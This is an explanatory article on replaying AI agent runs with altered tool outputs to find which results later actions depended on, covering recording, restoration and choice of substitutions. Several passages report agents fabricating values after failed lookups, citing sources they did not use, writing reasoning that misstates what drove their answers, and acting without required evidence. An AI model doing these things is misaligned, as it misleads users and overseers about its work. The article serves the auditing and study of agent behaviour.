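# Replaying AI agents with changed tool outputs to find what their later actions depended on

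## What the method measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, such as a web search, a database query, a command on a computer or a payment system, and choosing each step based on the results so far. Developers, auditors and anyone investigating a failure often want to know which results a particular step depended on. One way to test this is to restore the agent's environment to the moment of a tool call, change what the tool returned, and let the agent continue. Its later actions can then be compared with what it does when the original result is kept.

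### The loop and the record it leaves

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, with an example session in which the model runs tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, re-runs the tests and reports the fix.

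A tool output is whatever a call returns, such as a search result, a reply from another program, the contents of a file, or an error. The prefix is the exact text given to the model at a given step, including earlier actions and outputs. In Codex, each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so the text normally only grows. When it gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items to represent it, which Bolin calls compaction. After that, the prefix may no longer contain an early output word for word.

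The ordered record of actions and outputs is the trajectory. Here is a small one, with constructed figures. A customer of an online shop complains that a parcel came late, and an agent deals with the complaint in five calls:

1. It opens the order record. The price was $40.
2. It opens the policy page. Customers get half the price back if delivery is more than 5 days late.
3. It opens the shipping record. The parcel was 8 days late.
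4. It refunds $20, and the payment system returns a confirmation.
5. It e-mails the customer to announce the refund.

The test goes back to the third call and returns "2 days" instead of "8 days". A substitution is a change like this one, which replaces one recorded output and leaves everything before it unchanged. The continuation is the part of the run that the agent then generates. The policy pays nothing for a parcel that is 2 days late, so an agent that applies the rule should now make no payment and write a different e-mail.

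Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, which presents an open-source tool for tracing agent failures to their causes, writes such a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The starting state s₀ holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. Each aₖ is an action, and each oₖ is the output it returned. Shah writes sₖ for the exact state in which the agent chooses aₖ, and treats the action as a random draw from the model's probabilities given that state. The last item, y, is a score between 0 and 1 for the run's outcome, computed by a rule the user supplies. In the refund run, n is 5, o₃ is "8 days late", and y might be 1 if the customer got the right amount.

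### Effect and dependence

Let E be a description of some later action, such as "the agent refunds $20", and let oₖ′ be the changed output. The effect of oₖ on E is

P(E | sₖ, aₖ, oₖ) − P(E | sₖ, aₖ, oₖ′)

The runs behind both terms share the same prefix, call and restored environment, and differ only in what the call returned. An action depends on an output if changing the output changes the action's probability or content. The left-hand term comes from unchanged replays, which are control runs that restart at the same point and keep the original output. The recorded run alone can't supply this term, because a model may act differently when it gets the same text again.

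Suppose 19 of 20 unchanged replays end in a $20 refund, but only 1 of 20 continuations does after the change to "2 days". The estimated effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The measured effect depends on how E is worded. If the agent sends the customer an e-mail in all 40 continuations, the effect on "sends an e-mail" is zero, while the effect on "sends an e-mail announcing a $20 refund" may be as large as the effect on the refund itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do and why, distinguishes an output that "triggers" a step, meaning the step would not have happened without it, from an output that a step "depends on", meaning the output shaped the step's arguments. The definition above covers both.

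The method also measures a total effect. The e-mail comes after the refund, so the shipping record may affect the e-mail directly, or only because the agent no longer has a refund to announce. Shah acknowledges the same limit for that tool's estimates. Isolating the direct effect would require using the same randomness in runs whose texts have already diverged, which Shah does not do.

Only later actions can depend on an output, so a run of five actions has ten pairs of an output and a later action to test. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected failed agent runs from a simulated retail back office, with an average length of 66 steps. A run of that length has 2,145 pairs, but 65 substitutions would test them all, since each one tests every action that comes after it.

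### Other things one could change

Replacing a tool output is one of five interventions that Shah defines. In the software, they are named do_resample, do_action, do_observation, do_context and do_policy, where "observation" means the tool output and "policy" means the model.

| Intervention | In the refund run | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Resample a decision | Draw the fourth action again from the same prefix | How often would the agent decide otherwise with nothing changed? |
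| Force an action | Make the agent refund $40 | What follows from that action? |
| Replace an output | Return "2 days" for "8 days" | Which later actions would differ if the tool had returned something else? |
| Edit the context | Soften the customer's complaint | How much does this part of the history matter from here on? |
| Swap the model | Hand over to another model at the fourth step | Would a different agent have done the same? |

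Resampling measures how much a decision varies when everything before it stays the same. If twenty fresh draws at the fourth step all give a $20 refund, something in the prefix had already determined the decision. The draws can't show what it was, because the policy page, the shipping record and the customer's tone are all in the prefix and don't change between draws. Shah still bases the tool's attributions on resampling, because they are meant to identify which decision made the run fail, and validates them on small synthetic models with known causes. The tool can also replace an output, but Shah doesn't validate that operation separately.

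Forcing an agent to take a different action tests how the action affects what happens afterward. Canale and Soulis do this on tasks that include compensation claims for late deliveries, which are similar to the constructed case. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software then restores the environment, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate of replays that keep the agent's own action. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, so a single better action would have rescued many of these runs. The score doesn't measure what led the agent to the bad action.

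Editing the context is the closest alternative to replacing an output, because the context contains old outputs that can be edited there. The two methods differ in when the change is made. If an experimenter changes "8 days" to "2 days" just before the fifth call, the agent sees a history in which it has already refunded $20 for a parcel 2 days late, and its e-mail may be a reaction to that oddity. Changing the figure when the tool returns it avoids this inconsistency, because everything after the change is the agent's own response to the new figure. Swapping the model keeps the information fixed but tests a different agent.

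Shah measures effects on the final score y. Comparing individual actions can detect effects that y misses. For example, if y only records whether the agent closed the complaint, it will be 1 with or without the refund, and the substitution will seem to have had no effect.

### Four claims about one output

It is easy to slide between four different claims about the shipping record and the refund:

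- The record was in the agent's context when it issued the refund. This is exposure.
- The record supports the refund: together with the policy, it warrants paying $20.
- The agent said that it paid because the parcel was 8 days late.
- The refund depended on the record.

Wang and colleagues sort claims like these by the evidence needed to establish them. The software's log is enough to establish exposure. A third party can judge support by reading the two texts, whether or not any agent ever saw them. They rank the agent's own statement, a self-report, as the weakest kind of evidence. Establishing dependence requires rerunning the agent with the source removed or altered, or using a comparable technique such as tracking how data flows through the program. They make an exception for steps that the surrounding software launches by itself, such as an automatic retry after an error, where the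 log is enough to establish dependence.

A step is usually exposed to items it doesn't depend on. Wang and colleagues note that it may take in ten items and depend on only one. Support and dependence can also each occur without the other. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.026) between how well a document on its own helped a model answer a question and how much removing it hurt a search agent's run. An action can also depend on something that doesn't support it. For example, if a line in the order record says that the customer writes a popular shopping blog, and that line leads the agent to pay, the refund depends on something that doesn't justify it.

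*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as supported only if the agent has established every required fact, about the right item, before acting. An agent that looks up one charge and then refunds a different charge of the same amount has acted without support, even if the refund turns out to be correct. Lin, Cao and colleagues also tested three agents on 43 cases with one decisive record withheld. The share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, so the actions did depend on the record, but the agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have supplied it, though not necessarily before acting. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had called the right tool would have passed those 65 runs.

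### Why reading the run is not enough

Two agents can make the same five calls on this customer's complaint, and may well send the same email, but decide on the refund differently. One compares the delay with the policy. The other opens the same three pages but refunds half the price to anyone who complains about a late parcel, regardless of what is on them. If the transcripts are identical, reading them can't distinguish the agents. When a replay changes the delay to "2 days", the first agent no longer gives the refund, but the second still does.

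A human annotator works from that same transcript. Annotators can judge support well enough because they can see both texts, but they can only guess at dependence, which concerns runs that never took place. Canale and Soulis make a related complaint about benchmarks that require identifying the "decisive step" of a failed run. They object that the label is one person's judgement and that an equally good repair elsewhere in the run counts as an error.

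That leaves the agent's own account, which may name a source the agent didn't use. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They call a citation faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal impact on it. A model that learned the answer in training can write it down first and then look for a passage that fits, which they call post-rationalization. They estimate that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful.

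Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They copied four words of the model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, though the Ledger article was still there. This happened for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of the cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 percent on a set drawn from the web. Without the added words the rate was zero. The results show that a citation can follow surface wording while the answer comes from somewhere else, but the rates may not carry over to current agents because the test used a small 2024 model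 that answered from five fixed passages.

An agent's account can also mislead by casting doubt on a source that the agent then followed. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered tool outputs for 14 models. When a search returned a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it in their final answer 68.0 percent of the time on average. In the arithmetic tasks, the researchers scaled each number that a code tool printed by a factor chosen in advance, often flipping its sign too. These tasks give clearer evidence, because a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by itself. On average the models reported the altered number in 35.5 percent of runs with the milder errors. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning. In the runs where they gave the altered number as their answer, that reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9 and 96.0 percent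 of the time and contained the correct value 73.0 and 64.2 percent of the time. Someone reading it would conclude that the model had recognized the tool's error, and would be wrong about what the answer depended on. Wang and colleagues caution more generally that reading a reasoning trace, which the model wrote, is not the same as observing the computation that produced the action.

### Behaviour, and what lies behind it

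Replay doesn't show the computation inside the model that led to an action. If an agent stops issuing a refund when "8 days" is changed to "2 days", the model may have compared 2 with the 5-day threshold, or it may have a looser tendency to refuse when the delay sounds short. Both would produce the same effect. Lin and colleagues say their interventions measure behavioural responses and leave the model's internal interpretation open. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say an effect applies to one agent at one step, and they don't claim that it transfers to another agent reading the same document.

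A model can use a tool output and still show an effect of zero when that output is changed. An agent that applies the policy correctly will pay $20 whether the record shows "8 days" or "7 days". If a message from the courier elsewhere in the context repeats the original figure, the agent may still pay the refund even when the record is changed to "2 days".

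## Recording a run and restoring it to a chosen step

To change the shipping record in the refund run, an experimenter first has to restore the run to the agent's third tool call, after the tool has run but before the model reads the result. The model's input text and everything its tools can read or change have to match the original run. Otherwise, if the agent no longer pays the $20, an accidental difference in the restored run could be the cause, rather than the change from "8 days" to "2 days".

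### What to save

The record must contain the exact prefix that the surrounding software sent to the model at every step. A summary may omit the detail that swayed the agent. If the software compacted the history during the run, the record must include the compacted text word for word, because compacting the history again could produce different text.

The record should include tool outputs in full, including errors, because an agent that gets an error may retry or change its plan. Error text can also change slightly when a run is re-executed. When Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed old agent runs in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, two failed a strict comparison only because the software printed error messages differently. The differences were an extra line in an error trace and a suggested correction for an unknown name.

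The record also needs the state of the world, including files, databases, running programs, the clock and any random number generators. The clock matters even for simple pages, since one that shows a parcel as delivered "3 days ago" will show "4 days ago" tomorrow. For a random number generator, the record needs both the seed and the generator's current position, because the seed fixes a sequence of numbers and each draw moves the generator one place along it.

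The last items to record are the model's version and its sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much its choice of words varies. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay protocol, calls for recording the settings the experimenter requested, the settings the software actually sent, the tool definitions, the parser that reads the model's tool requests, and the rule for ending a run. Hosted models also change over time, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee that calls to remote models will repeat exactly. Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently.

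*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts the things a run depends on into three classes, which help in deciding what to save. Some are deterministic and can be run again, like halving $40. Some can be replayed from a saved copy, like the policy page. The rest vary and nobody captured them, as with a courier's live tracking site, so no replay can reproduce them.

Recording a run takes little time or storage. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) reports 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes for each recorded call. These measurements come from six very small agents, so a long run with large outputs will take more space. Chawla and Koul's software also removes secrets before it writes the record. That is sensible for records that a team will share, but it is a drawback for replay, because a prefix with a blanked-out field is no longer the text the model received.

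### Exact and rebuilt prompts

Many logs store the user's message, tool names, arguments and outputs as separate fields instead of the prompt itself. A script can reassemble a prompt from these fields later, but the result may differ from the original even if it looks right. The script may list the tools in another order, shorten a long output, or leave out a reminder that the original software had inserted.

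Sinha (2026) faced this problem in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, a study of whether a model's internal activity can predict an unsafe tool call. If the prompt used for the measurement differs from the one that produced the decision, a signal may be an artifact of the reconstruction. Sinha therefore labelled each measurement "exact_prefix" if it used text exported at the time of the decision, or "normalized_replay" if it used text rebuilt from logged fields.

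If the changed and unchanged replays both start from the same rebuilt prompt, comparing them is still a fair substitution test. But the test measures what the agent depends on when given a prompt it never received in the recorded run, where it may have depended on something else.

A rebuilt prompt can also include information from later in the run. Some of Sinha's early prompts included the tool call that the model was about to propose, along with details of the attack under study, and this inflated the results. Sinha found the leak because the record of each run included its settings and a hash of each prompt, which is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any character changes. The same leak could occur in the refund run if a script fetched the order record again, because the page would now show a $20 refund that the agent had not yet made at the third call.

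### Re-executing the recorded actions

One way to restore a run to a chosen step is to start from the initial state and rerun the recorded actions up to that step, without calling the model. This rebuilds files, databases and the memory of running programs together, and it requires storing only the initial state and the list of actions. It works as long as the same actions always produce the same results.

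Canale and Soulis built OpsWorld, the simulated retail office used in ReplayRCA, to meet that condition. Its entire state is a dictionary, a plain data structure that holds the customers, orders, refunds, documents, support tickets, stock levels and sent e-mails. Each of its 15 tools computes its output only from that dictionary and the call's arguments. The agent's instructions fix the date at 1 September 2026. The software generates the photographed forms and handwritten notes in the hardest tasks from the task's seed, so they are identical each time.

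To restore a step, the software generates the starting state and compares its hash with the stored one. If the hashes differ because someone has changed the task generator, the software doesn't score the task. Otherwise, it executes every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that every output matches the record byte for byte. It makes a change and returns control to the agent only after these checks. The study included 6,258 continuations. Canale and Soulis expect the protocol to work with containers, databases and virtual machines, but they haven't demonstrated it.

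Restoring a run is harder in older environments that weren't designed for it. Liu and Lu tried it with AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for tasks such as e-mail, music and payments. They reran the unchanged agent code from all 71 failed runs in a set recorded with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A run passed if it printed the same text, made the same database changes and got the same test verdict in each of two separate attempts. With the declared seed and time limit, 42 of the 71 passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

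Of the 29 failures, 25 began with different expiry text, because AppWorld gives each login token a randomly chosen expiry time. All 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only one of the 30 runs with more logins did. When Liu and Lu let the 25 runs with different expiry text continue to the end, 24 finished with the right database changes and verdict, and one ran out of time. This result is less reassuring for a live agent, which might act on the different text.

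Two restorations can pass all three checks and still behave differently afterwards. One run contained 20 login calls, which returned 20 different tokens without the resets and the same token every time with them. Both versions passed. Liu and Lu then logged out with the current token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked in the version with 20 tokens but failed in the other, because the logout had cancelled its only token. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in the program's memory, so the database comparison had missed it.

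Re-execution also gets slower as runs get longer. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed a version for coding agents that copied the files back, restarted the agent and repeated its actions. It took 14.2 seconds per restoration. Repeating actions took about half of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45 percent.

Outside a simulation, the method can fail. A website's content may have changed, an outside service may have shut down or changed the format of its replies, and a background job may finish earlier or later than it did the first time. Worst of all, the method repeats actions that have real consequences. If the refund run used a real payment system, restoring it to its fifth call this way would pay the customer another $20.

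### Serving outputs from a log

In the second method, the software returns the recorded outputs of the steps before the chosen one instead of repeating those steps, and only what follows runs live. A saved web page comes back exactly as it was, even if the site has since disappeared, and the software does not repeat any payments made in the earlier steps.

In Chronicle, a developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route through the program. Each time a run passes one of these points, Chronicle saves an envelope, an unalterable record of the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. Chronicle labels the envelopes by name and occurrence, so three model calls become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].

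In a full replay, every output comes from an envelope and the model is never called. In cut-point replay, which Chawla and Koul designed for testing repairs to an agent's code, the user chooses which points run live. In one of their six incidents, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test serves the agent's first decision from the record, then runs the trading tool and the final model call live. The test fails with the faulty tool and passes once the tool limits the size of an order. The tests gave the right verdicts on all six incidents. Because the models were simulated, these results show that the mechanism works but not how well a real model's run would repeat.

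Substituting a tool output can work the same way. In the refund run, the log would supply the order record and the policy page, the experimenter would supply "2 days" as the result of the third call, and every later step would run live.

Chronicle detects mismatches between the recording and the replay by counting calls. If the agent's code reaches a recorded point more or fewer times than before, the replay stops with an error. The count can't catch a change in the sequence of calls. Suppose the order record and the policy page both come from a tool named open_page. If revised code opens the policy page first, it will receive the order record, because that was the first recorded output of open_page, and the count will still match. Chawla and Koul say that a hash sensitive to sequence would catch this, but the version they tested doesn't have one.

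Shadow's *Sandboxed deterministic replay*, the documentation of another replay tool, describes looking up recorded results by tool name and arguments instead. That prevents this mix-up, but two identical calls then share one key. If an agent reads the order before and after issuing a refund, the key alone doesn't determine which version to return.

A log preserves only text, with no working system behind it. An envelope holds a tool's input and output, but not any change the tool made inside a database. If the live part of the run needs that database, someone has to restore it by other means. A call that the recorded agent never made has no stored output. Chronicle also can't yet record parallel tool calls properly, and when a recorded call ended in an error, the replay doesn't raise that error again.

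Anyone using an existing product should check that the changed output reaches the agent. Shadow has a function that replaces one tool result and lets the agent continue. NovaFabric has an experimental mode for similar tests, but a substituted tool output changes only the saved record of the replay and never reaches the program being rerun. A dependence test in that mode would show no effect for any output, even one the agent relied on heavily.

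### Loading a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment where the tools run. It may include only the file system, or a whole container (a group of programs with their own isolated files) or virtual machine. Loading a snapshot from step 60 takes about as long as loading one from step 3, and the tools don't have to be deterministic up to that step, because the earlier tool calls aren't run again.

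File snapshots are the simplest method, but they omit the memory of running programs. Dong and colleagues explain that files and memory have to be saved and restored together. If only the files are restored, a program that is still running may hold contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. A program restored without its files will be working with files that have changed since its memory was saved. Some coding agents reset their files with Git, a version-control program, and so lose things like the state of a debugging session.

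Saving everything used to take long enough to discourage frequent use. Dong and colleagues compared their own system, DeltaBox, with two that copy whole virtual machines, on agents that search for ways to repair code:

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In these runs, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the program's memory and about 0.005 percent of the files. DeltaBox saves these changes while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the agent loses no time. When DeltaBox no longer has a ready copy of the program in memory, restoring a step takes 9.3 ms. DeltaBox restores the agent's program and the files of its task, but not other files on the same virtual machine.

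Some tools hold so much in memory that copying them takes more time and memory than any other step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with chip-design software in *TimeTravelContainer*. Saving a session to disk and opening it in a second copy of the software took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. Their system instead duplicates the running container, which took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. The copies share memory, and only the parts that a copy changes take up new space. After some further work in each copy, six copies of the smaller session used 12.2 gigabytes instead of 27.9, and six of the larger used 40.9 instead of 62.4. These reductions matter for a test that starts 40 continuations from the same point.

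A fast snapshot can still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested their own snapshot software on 24 states of a benchmark whose tools can fail at random. They continued from each state with a fixed script, so that no model could add variation. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original, uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 states when it was 20 percent.

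The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Each restored copy started the sequence of random numbers from the beginning, while the original run was partway through it, so different calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 states matched. Re-executing the recorded actions also matched in all 24, because it made the same random draws. The final score was the same in every case, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the fault.

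They had a different problem with AppWorld. Copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program was still using a copy of the database in memory. There was no error message, and they discovered the failure only by comparing hashes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed other methods that restart agents partway through a run, including Shah's, and found no reported measurement of how often restored runs agreed with the originals.

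### Effects outside the sandbox

A snapshot covers only the sandbox, the isolated area in which an agent's tools run. If the agent has issued a refund and e-mailed the customer, loading an earlier snapshot restores the agent's local notes about the refund but doesn't reverse the payment or remove the e-mail from the customer's inbox.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends restoration to some outside services by undoing the agent's changes there. The software sits between the agent and a database. It saves the old values before the agent changes any rows, then records which rows the change affected. To go back, it reverses the changes from last to first, then restores the local files and programs. It takes snapshots between tool calls, with the local programs frozen, so that the local state and the database state are from the same moment. The system added 1 to 3 percent to the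 time that tasks took.

The approach has limits that affect a substitution test. Planarian blocks any request that it can't undo, so it would block the e-mail in the refund run. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. When it makes several copies of a sandbox, the copies can use the outside service only if that service can create separate branches, as some databases can. With a database that can't branch, the replays would have to run one at a time.

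Planarian also keeps the agent's full conversation when it goes back to an earlier step, and adds a note about what happened in the abandoned attempt. This helps an agent learn from its mistakes, but it would invalidate a dependence test, where the agent must receive the original prefix with no sign of an earlier attempt.

For payments and messages, it is safer to keep the live part of a replay from reaching anything real. In OpsWorld, an e-mail is just an entry in the dictionary. Shadow can run a developer's real tools with network connections and new programs blocked, file writes redirected to a temporary folder and, if the user asks, the clock fixed. Its documentation describes this as best-effort isolation, not a security boundary, so leaving working payment credentials within the agent's reach would be unwise.

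### Tests for a restoration

Before changing any output, an experimenter should confirm the following:

1. The prompt at the restored step has the same hash as the recorded prompt.
2. Every earlier tool output matches the record byte for byte, including errors.
3. The files, database rows, clock and random number generators match a copy saved at that step. This comparison has to come before any scoring program runs. In Liu and Lu's audit, exporting the database after scoring would have cut the number of matching runs from 68 to 58, because scoring could redirect the export to a different database.
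4. A fixed script of further tool calls gives the same results in the restored copy as in a run that nobody interrupted. Agreement between two restored copies isn't enough.
5. The comparison detects deliberate damage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in 15 saved states and detected all 45 alterations, although a check like this can't reveal something that the snapshot never included.
6. A change made in one copy doesn't appear in another, and no payment, message or other request reaches a real service.
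7. The published results count the restorations that failed or never finished, along with those that passed.

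## Choosing what the changed output says

After rewinding the refund run to its third call, the experimenter has to decide what the agent will read instead of "8 days". Because the options test different things, the refund may seem to depend on the shipping record with one replacement but not another.

### Six kinds of change

| Change | What the third call returns | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the output | An empty reply | Does the agent still pay if it learns nothing from the shipping system? |
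| Return an error | "Shipping service unavailable" | What does the agent do when it knows the lookup failed? |
| Blank one field | The full record with no figure for the delay | What does the agent do when only the delay is missing? |
| Insert a neutral text | A notice about parcel sizes, as long as the record | Does the content matter, or only that a reply of this length came back? |
| Swap in another valid value | "12 days" | Does a later action use the exact figure? |
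| Contradict a condition for the action | "2 days" | Does the refund depend on the parcel being more than 5 days late? |

The last two changes can give different results for the same agent. At 12 days the policy still pays $20, so an agent that applies it will issue the same refund, though its e-mail may apologize for a 12-day delay. At 2 days the refund should disappear. An experimenter who tried only "12 days" would conclude that the e-mail depends on the record but find no sign that the refund does.

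Contradicting a condition is usually the best way to test a decision like this one, because it gives an agent that uses the record a definite reason to act differently, and the experimenter can work out the right response in advance.

A neutral text is hard to write. If a shipping system answers a query with a notice about parcel sizes, the query has failed from the agent's point of view. Even a text that gives no guidance about the task can change an agent's behaviour. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, added such a note to agents' histories. It had no measurable effect on one benchmark, but on AppWorld a similar note raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 6.7 percentage points.

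### How agents react to a gap

Deleting the record removes the figure and also leaves the agent with a lookup that returned nothing. The agent might then retry the lookup, accept the customer's claim about the delay, refuse to pay, or make up a number.

Replacing a tool output with an error, or leaving it out, can suggest a dependence that doesn't exist or hide one that does. An agent that refunds anyone who complains, whatever the shipping record shows, may stop and report a technical problem if the shipping system returns an error. The refund will then seem to depend on a record that the agent never used. An agent that did use the record may still pay the refund when the record is missing, because the customer has already said that the parcel was late.

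When a changed output lacks the value the agent needs, what it contains instead matters a great deal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values in fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made every lookup return something unusable. They instructed the model to base its answer on the value that the tool returned. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or if it gave a false reason for not answering.

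| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error status | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The model had no usable value in any of these cases, yet it behaved very differently across them. In the refund run, an error and a blanked-out delay could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the refund depends on the shipping record. The model's instructions also affected the rate for redacted values, which was 30.2 percent without the sentence about relying on the tool's value.

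Deletion also misses dependence when the agent can get the same information elsewhere. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines whether removing a passage reveals that a model's claim came from it. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. According to the paper, the scores are low because a model can often produce the same value from its other sources or from memory. Replacing the value with a false one avoids part of this problem. If "2 days" appears only in the changed record, and the e-mail says that the parcel was 2 days late, the figure almost certainly came from that record.

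An agent can also reach the original answer by elimination. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents questions about single-cell biology along with the data needed to answer them. In one run, they deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells, from the data and then asked which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it as "the only option left". The deletion had removed the evidence for PECAM1 but left the evidence against the other options.

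Zhang and Li also made versions of the data that pointed to a different answer. On ten questions about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58 percent of runs. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names so that the agents couldn't use what they already knew about them, the figure rose to 93 percent. A false value is therefore most informative when the model has no prior knowledge of the true one, as with the delay of one particular parcel but not with a well-known fact.

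Deletion suits some outputs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues remove one document from a list of ten search results, which leaves a shorter list with no obvious gap. An error is the right change if the question is how an agent handles an outage.

### Withholding a record and contradicting it

Lin and colleagues tried both approaches in their benchmark, SafeActBench. For 22 of the 43 tasks in the withholding test described earlier, they also wrote a contradicted version, in which the record was available but one field violated a condition for the action. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in the agent software associated with its model family.

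Contradicting the record lowered the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, compared with 37.2 to 45.2 points for withholding it.

When the record was withheld, the agents still acted in about half of the runs, and they queried the affected tool more often. The average number of queries per run rose from 1.12 to 2.57 for DeepSeek, from 1.14 to 1.74 for GLM and from 1.30 to 2.26 for Qwen. Part of the change in the agents' behavior was therefore a reaction to finding the record missing.

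The study doesn't establish that agents respond more strongly to a contradiction than to a missing record, because the larger drops come from only 22 of the 43 tasks, and those tasks may differ from the rest. Lin and colleagues compared the two changes on identical tasks when they ran DeepSeek and GLM in a second piece of agent software, called Inspect. DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 tasks under each change, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 under one and 6 of 22 under the other. When each change was measured on its own set of tasks, DeepSeek's drops in Inspect were 45.2 points for a missing record and 70.0 for a contradiction, so the difference in that configuration comes from the choice of tasks.

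The experiment shows that these agents' actions respond to the evidence, whichever way it is changed, but not that an agent that stopped understood why it should. Some runs counted as not acting because they ended with an invalid output, and each task had only one run per change.

Two further tests also withheld the decisive record but changed the context in which it was missing. In the first, the agent received the relevant tool replies together as a package. The number of runs with an action fell from 23 to 18 of 43 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 14 for GLM and from 23 to 13 for Qwen, though only Qwen's drop was clearly different from zero. In the second, the person requesting the action said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Despite this reassurance, DeepSeek acted in only 6 of the 43 tasks, GLM in 10 and Qwen in 6. The measured effect of withholding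 a record therefore depends heavily on the context in which the agent finds it missing.

### A failed lookup and two false ones

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, compared the effects of returning an error and returning false values from the same kind of tool call. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark with 114 retail tasks and 16 tools. In each task they changed the reply to one call that fetches an order's details, the first such call after the opening one.

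To be eligible, a task needed such a call with at least one action after it, had to replay without error, and had to start from an order record that agreed with what the customer believed. That left 53 tasks. Xu and colleagues wrote up to three changed replies for each:

- The failed reply replaced the whole record with an error message that the benchmark itself produces. This was possible in all 53 tasks.
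- A false order status replaced the true one with another of the seven legal statuses, which changes what the shop's policy allows. This was possible in 46 tasks.
- A false payment identifier had the right form but didn't belong to the customer. This was possible in 37 tasks.

Xu and colleagues built each prefix by replaying the benchmark's reference actions rather than letting the agent run freely. They then inserted the original or changed tool output and had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, score 17 possible next steps, one for each tool and one for replying to the customer. They computed each probability directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated runs to estimate it.

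In 31 of the 53 tasks, the model put almost all its probability on one action when given the original record, which left little room for a change to show. Xu and colleagues therefore counted changes in the most probable action among the other 22. Not every false value was possible in all 22 tasks.

| Changed reply | Tasks in which the leading next action changed |
|---|---|
| Error message | 15 of 22 |
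| False order status | 6 of 20 |
| False payment identifier | 0 of 16 |

The error changed the leading action most often in these counts, but the new leading actions were mostly attempts to recover. When later steps are included, the error changed the leading action 28 times. In 16 of those cases the model called a tool that reads the current state, and 14 of those 16 calls requested the same order again. The model retries failed lookups, and it might do so even for a record it had little use for, so the higher count doesn't show that the error is a more sensitive test.

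The false status, by contrast, changed the leading action 15 times, and never to a tool for checking the current state. Nine of the changes were to a tool that alters something, and eight of them were to the same tool. These cases are fewer, but they are better evidence that the content of the order record influences what the model does.

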